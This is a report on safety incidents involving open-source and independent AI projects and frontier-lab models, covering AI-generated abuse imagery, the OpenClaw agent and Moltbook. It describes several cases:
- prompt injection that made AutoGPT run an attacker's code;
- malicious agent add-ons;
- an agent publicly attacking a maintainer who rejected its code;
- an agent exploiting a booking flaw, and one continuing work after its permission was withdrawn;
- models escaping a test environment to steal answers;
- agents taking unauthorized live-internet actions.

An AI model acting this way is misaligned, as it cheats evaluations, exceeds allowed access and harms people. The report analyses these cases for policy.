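*AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) calls the arrival of open image models in 2021 and 2022 a significant step-change because people without technical skills could now misuse them. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that tracks abuse images, found more than 20,000 AI-made pictures on one dark-web forum in one month of 2023. It examined about 11,000 and judged nearly 3,000 to be illegal in Britain. Thorn warns that such pictures can revictimize real children and make it harder for police to identify those who need help.

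Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2, released in late 2022, but version 1.5 remained available. Runway removed its copy of 1.5 from Hugging Face in August 2024, saying it was retiring old research models as planned. Other users uploaded mirrors, and the model is still easy to find on the site. Hugging Face can refuse to host a model, as it did with GPT-4chan, but by 2024 version 1.5 had been in circulation for almost two years.

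Filtering the data more thoroughly would have helped only in part. CISPA's *Dataset Filtering Provides Only Limited Protection Against CSAM Generation in Text-to-Image Models*, a 2026 study led by Ana-Maria Cretu, examined a common proposal to remove pictures of children from the training data and found that people could get around the protection.

Version 1 took about 150,000 chip-hours to train, or roughly 5 × 10²² FLOP at typical efficiency. This is half the EU's lower compute threshold and 1/200 of the threshold for systemic risk. A law based on training compute would not have required anyone to test Version 1.

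### Agents from AutoGPT to OpenClaw

In March 2023, the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, open-source software that called OpenAI's GPT-4 repeatedly to pursue a goal over many steps. An anonymous user soon set up a version called ChaosGPT and told it to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons and posted threats on Twitter, but accomplished nothing. The German firm Positive Security showed that instructions hidden on a web page could make AutoGPT run an attacker's code when a user asked it to summarize the page.

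The same kind of software became much more useful as the models improved. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in late 2025. It runs on a person's own computer, where it reads messages and files and acts on them using a language model, usually one made by a large company. Steinberger joined OpenAI in February 2026 and said that a foundation would take over the project.

ClawDocs' *Known Vulnerabilities* reports that OpenClaw's old default settings opened its control point to the whole internet. In early 2026, the number of installations outsiders could reach rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in under a week, according to the security company Adversa AI. OpenClaw stored passwords and other credentials in plain text, so anyone who got into one of these machines could read them.

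Attackers also used ClawHub, where people share add-ons for OpenClaw. Anyone with a week-old GitHub account could upload one. In February 2026, Oren Yomtov of Koi Security checked all 2,857 add-ons and found that 341, or 12%, were malicious. OpenClaw then began scanning uploads with VirusTotal, Google's malware-checking service. But *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) cites research in which basic scanners missed up to 89% of malicious add-ons that hid the attack in ordinary-language instructions or spread it across several parts.

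An agent can also harm people without an attacker's help. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting program. When Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, the agent published a blog post accusing him of prejudice. Its operator was anonymous, so Shambaugh had nobody to complain to. In a milder case, an agent assigned to book a gym session exploited a flaw in the booking system to interfere with the queue, according to ClawBeat's *Security leaders must prepare for likely threats, not sensationalized agentic attacks* (2026).

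OpenClaw has fixed many faults but still tends to put convenience first. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, added a sandbox to contain untrusted code but left it off by default, and the release stores users' secrets unencrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026).

### Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* soon reported that the site had 1.5 million registered agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. People could register agents in bulk or post as agents themselves, with no checks by the site. These findings offered a simpler explanation for activity that had prompted excited talk of machines organizing themselves, and that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had called the most "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen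 recently.

Moltbook's founder had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code. Within minutes of looking, researchers at Wiz, a security company, found that anyone could read and change the site's main database. It contained 1.5 million login tokens, about 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which included users' keys for OpenAI's services. An attacker could have taken over any account or planted instructions for thousands of agents to read. Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook fixed the last vulnerability less than three hours later.

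Moltbook's founder could fix the fault for everyone because the site ran on a single central database. OpenClaw couldn't do that for its users. It patched several serious flaws on 30 January, but Securonix cites a finding that 78% of exposed installations were running older versions.

### Incidents at the frontier

The most sophisticated incidents of 2026 involved frontier labs' models. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that in July its models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's servers to steal the answers to a hacking test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a test the same month in which agents took 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5. The actions included an attempt to slip malicious code into a public project. Anthropic described four more cases in which a configuration error let Claude reach the real internet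 during tests that were supposed to be offline.

Comparing the number of these incidents with the number from independent projects would mean little, because the count depends first on what qualifies as an incident. The AI Incident Database's entry for The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023) lists LAION-5B as one incident with 18 press reports, but it could also be counted as 1,008 incidents or 2,236. GPT-4chan could be counted as one incident or 30,000. The database's *Yannic Kilcher* page also misattributes GPT-J to OpenAI, so anyone sorting incidents by developer would blame the wrong one.

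The number of incidents also depends on a model's capability. GPT-J could not have broken into Hugging Face, however carelessly it was tested, so the lack of such incidents among independent projects is weak evidence of their caution. Incident totals also depend on the number of users, which differs between labs and independent projects. Suppose a lab's model has a billion users and contributes to 1,000 serious incidents, while an independent model has 100,000 users and contributes to ten. The lab's total is 100 times higher, but its rate is one per million users, compared with 100 per million for the independent model.

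Hosted and open models differ most in how harm is reported. A lab that runs its own models keeps records and can search them. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that an automated scan had flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about. EleutherAI has no records of what people did with GPT-J. When Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in, it didn't know which model was responsible. The public found out five days later because OpenAI investigated and disclosed what it found. If the attacker had used downloaded weights, the model might never have been identified. Harm from open models is therefore probably undercounted.

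Outsiders still depend on what a lab chooses to disclose. Fortune (2026) reported that other AI executives demanded more details about the July break-in, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided reporters' questions while the company investigated. Open-source projects often publish their security flaws in detail, so they can look less secure than closed competitors with the same number of flaws.

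### What a safety framework would have prevented

| Case | Whose model or data | What could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| WormGPT | EleutherAI's model, according to the seller | Only withholding GPT-J |
| Later WormGPT products | Mistral's open weights; xAI's hosted model | Account checks at xAI; little for Mixtral after its release |
| GPT-4chan | Kilcher's model, built on EleutherAI's | An ethics review, and giving researchers the model only on request |
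| Links in LAION-5B | LAION's data | Fingerprint checks, for some of the links |
| Images made with Stable Diffusion | A university group and two start-ups, using LAION's data | Removing sexual images before training, in part |
| OpenClaw and Moltbook | Independent software, mostly using companies' models | Safe default settings and a security review |
| Test incidents of 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Tighter limits on internet access and live monitoring |

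A safety framework copied from a frontier lab would have prevented few of these cases. GPT-J would have passed any reasonable test for the dangerous capabilities these frameworks cover, and they don't address datasets or a website's database settings.

A broader policy requiring someone to consider how people might misuse a release would have had a better chance of preventing harm. It would plausibly have stopped the release of GPT-4chan, where the danger was obvious and a safer way to share the model was available. It might also have led Stable Diffusion's makers to remove pornography from the training data for the first version, rather than waiting until the second. The weights would then have been less useful to offenders, though offenders could still have trained the model on their own pictures.

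LAION could have taken the simple, specific precaution of checking links against existing lists. The two child-protection organizations' fingerprints matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, about half, and their lists would have been shorter in 2022. Thiel found most of the rest through a more elaborate search that also looked for pictures resembling known ones. A small nonprofit might reasonably have struggled to do that alone. Fortune (2023) reported that Thiel thought part of the problem was that competition had led many projects to be "effectively rushed to market".

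During tests, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's Claude reached the open internet, although both companies had safety frameworks. The immediate failure in both cases was in containing the model. An independent project that runs capable agents needs the same containment controls, whether or not it trains its own models.

### Faults that outsiders found

Thiel could examine LAION-5B because LAION had published it. Outsiders can't search training data that a company keeps secret, so they don't know whether it contains similar material. People who built on the original LAION-5B can also compare their copies with the reissued list and delete whatever is missing from it. The comparison doesn't reveal which links were illegal, because millions of harmless links are missing too.

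Open code brought similar benefits to the agent projects. AutoGPT's maintainers fixed the flaws that Positive Security reported in 2023. In 2026 the security company Trail of Bits audited OpenClaw under an OpenAI programme and confirmed 24 vulnerabilities, two of high severity, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026). The project fixed all the flaws it could act on. In one recurring flaw, an agent could keep working on a long task after its user had withdrawn permission. But publication also helps attackers find such flaws, and scanning for vulnerable machines increased worldwide after OpenClaw's were announced.

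Hugging Face's response to the July break-in is the best example of open weights helping a defender. Its staff needed to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder. They first tried leading commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on their own machines and finished in hours a job that would normally take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Running it locally also kept the stolen passwords in the logs from leaving the company. Delangue, whose business depends on open models, concluded that no single company working in secret will solve AI safety, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. An attacker can download GLM-5.2 as easily as a defender can, but Hugging Face's investigation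 would have been much slower without it.
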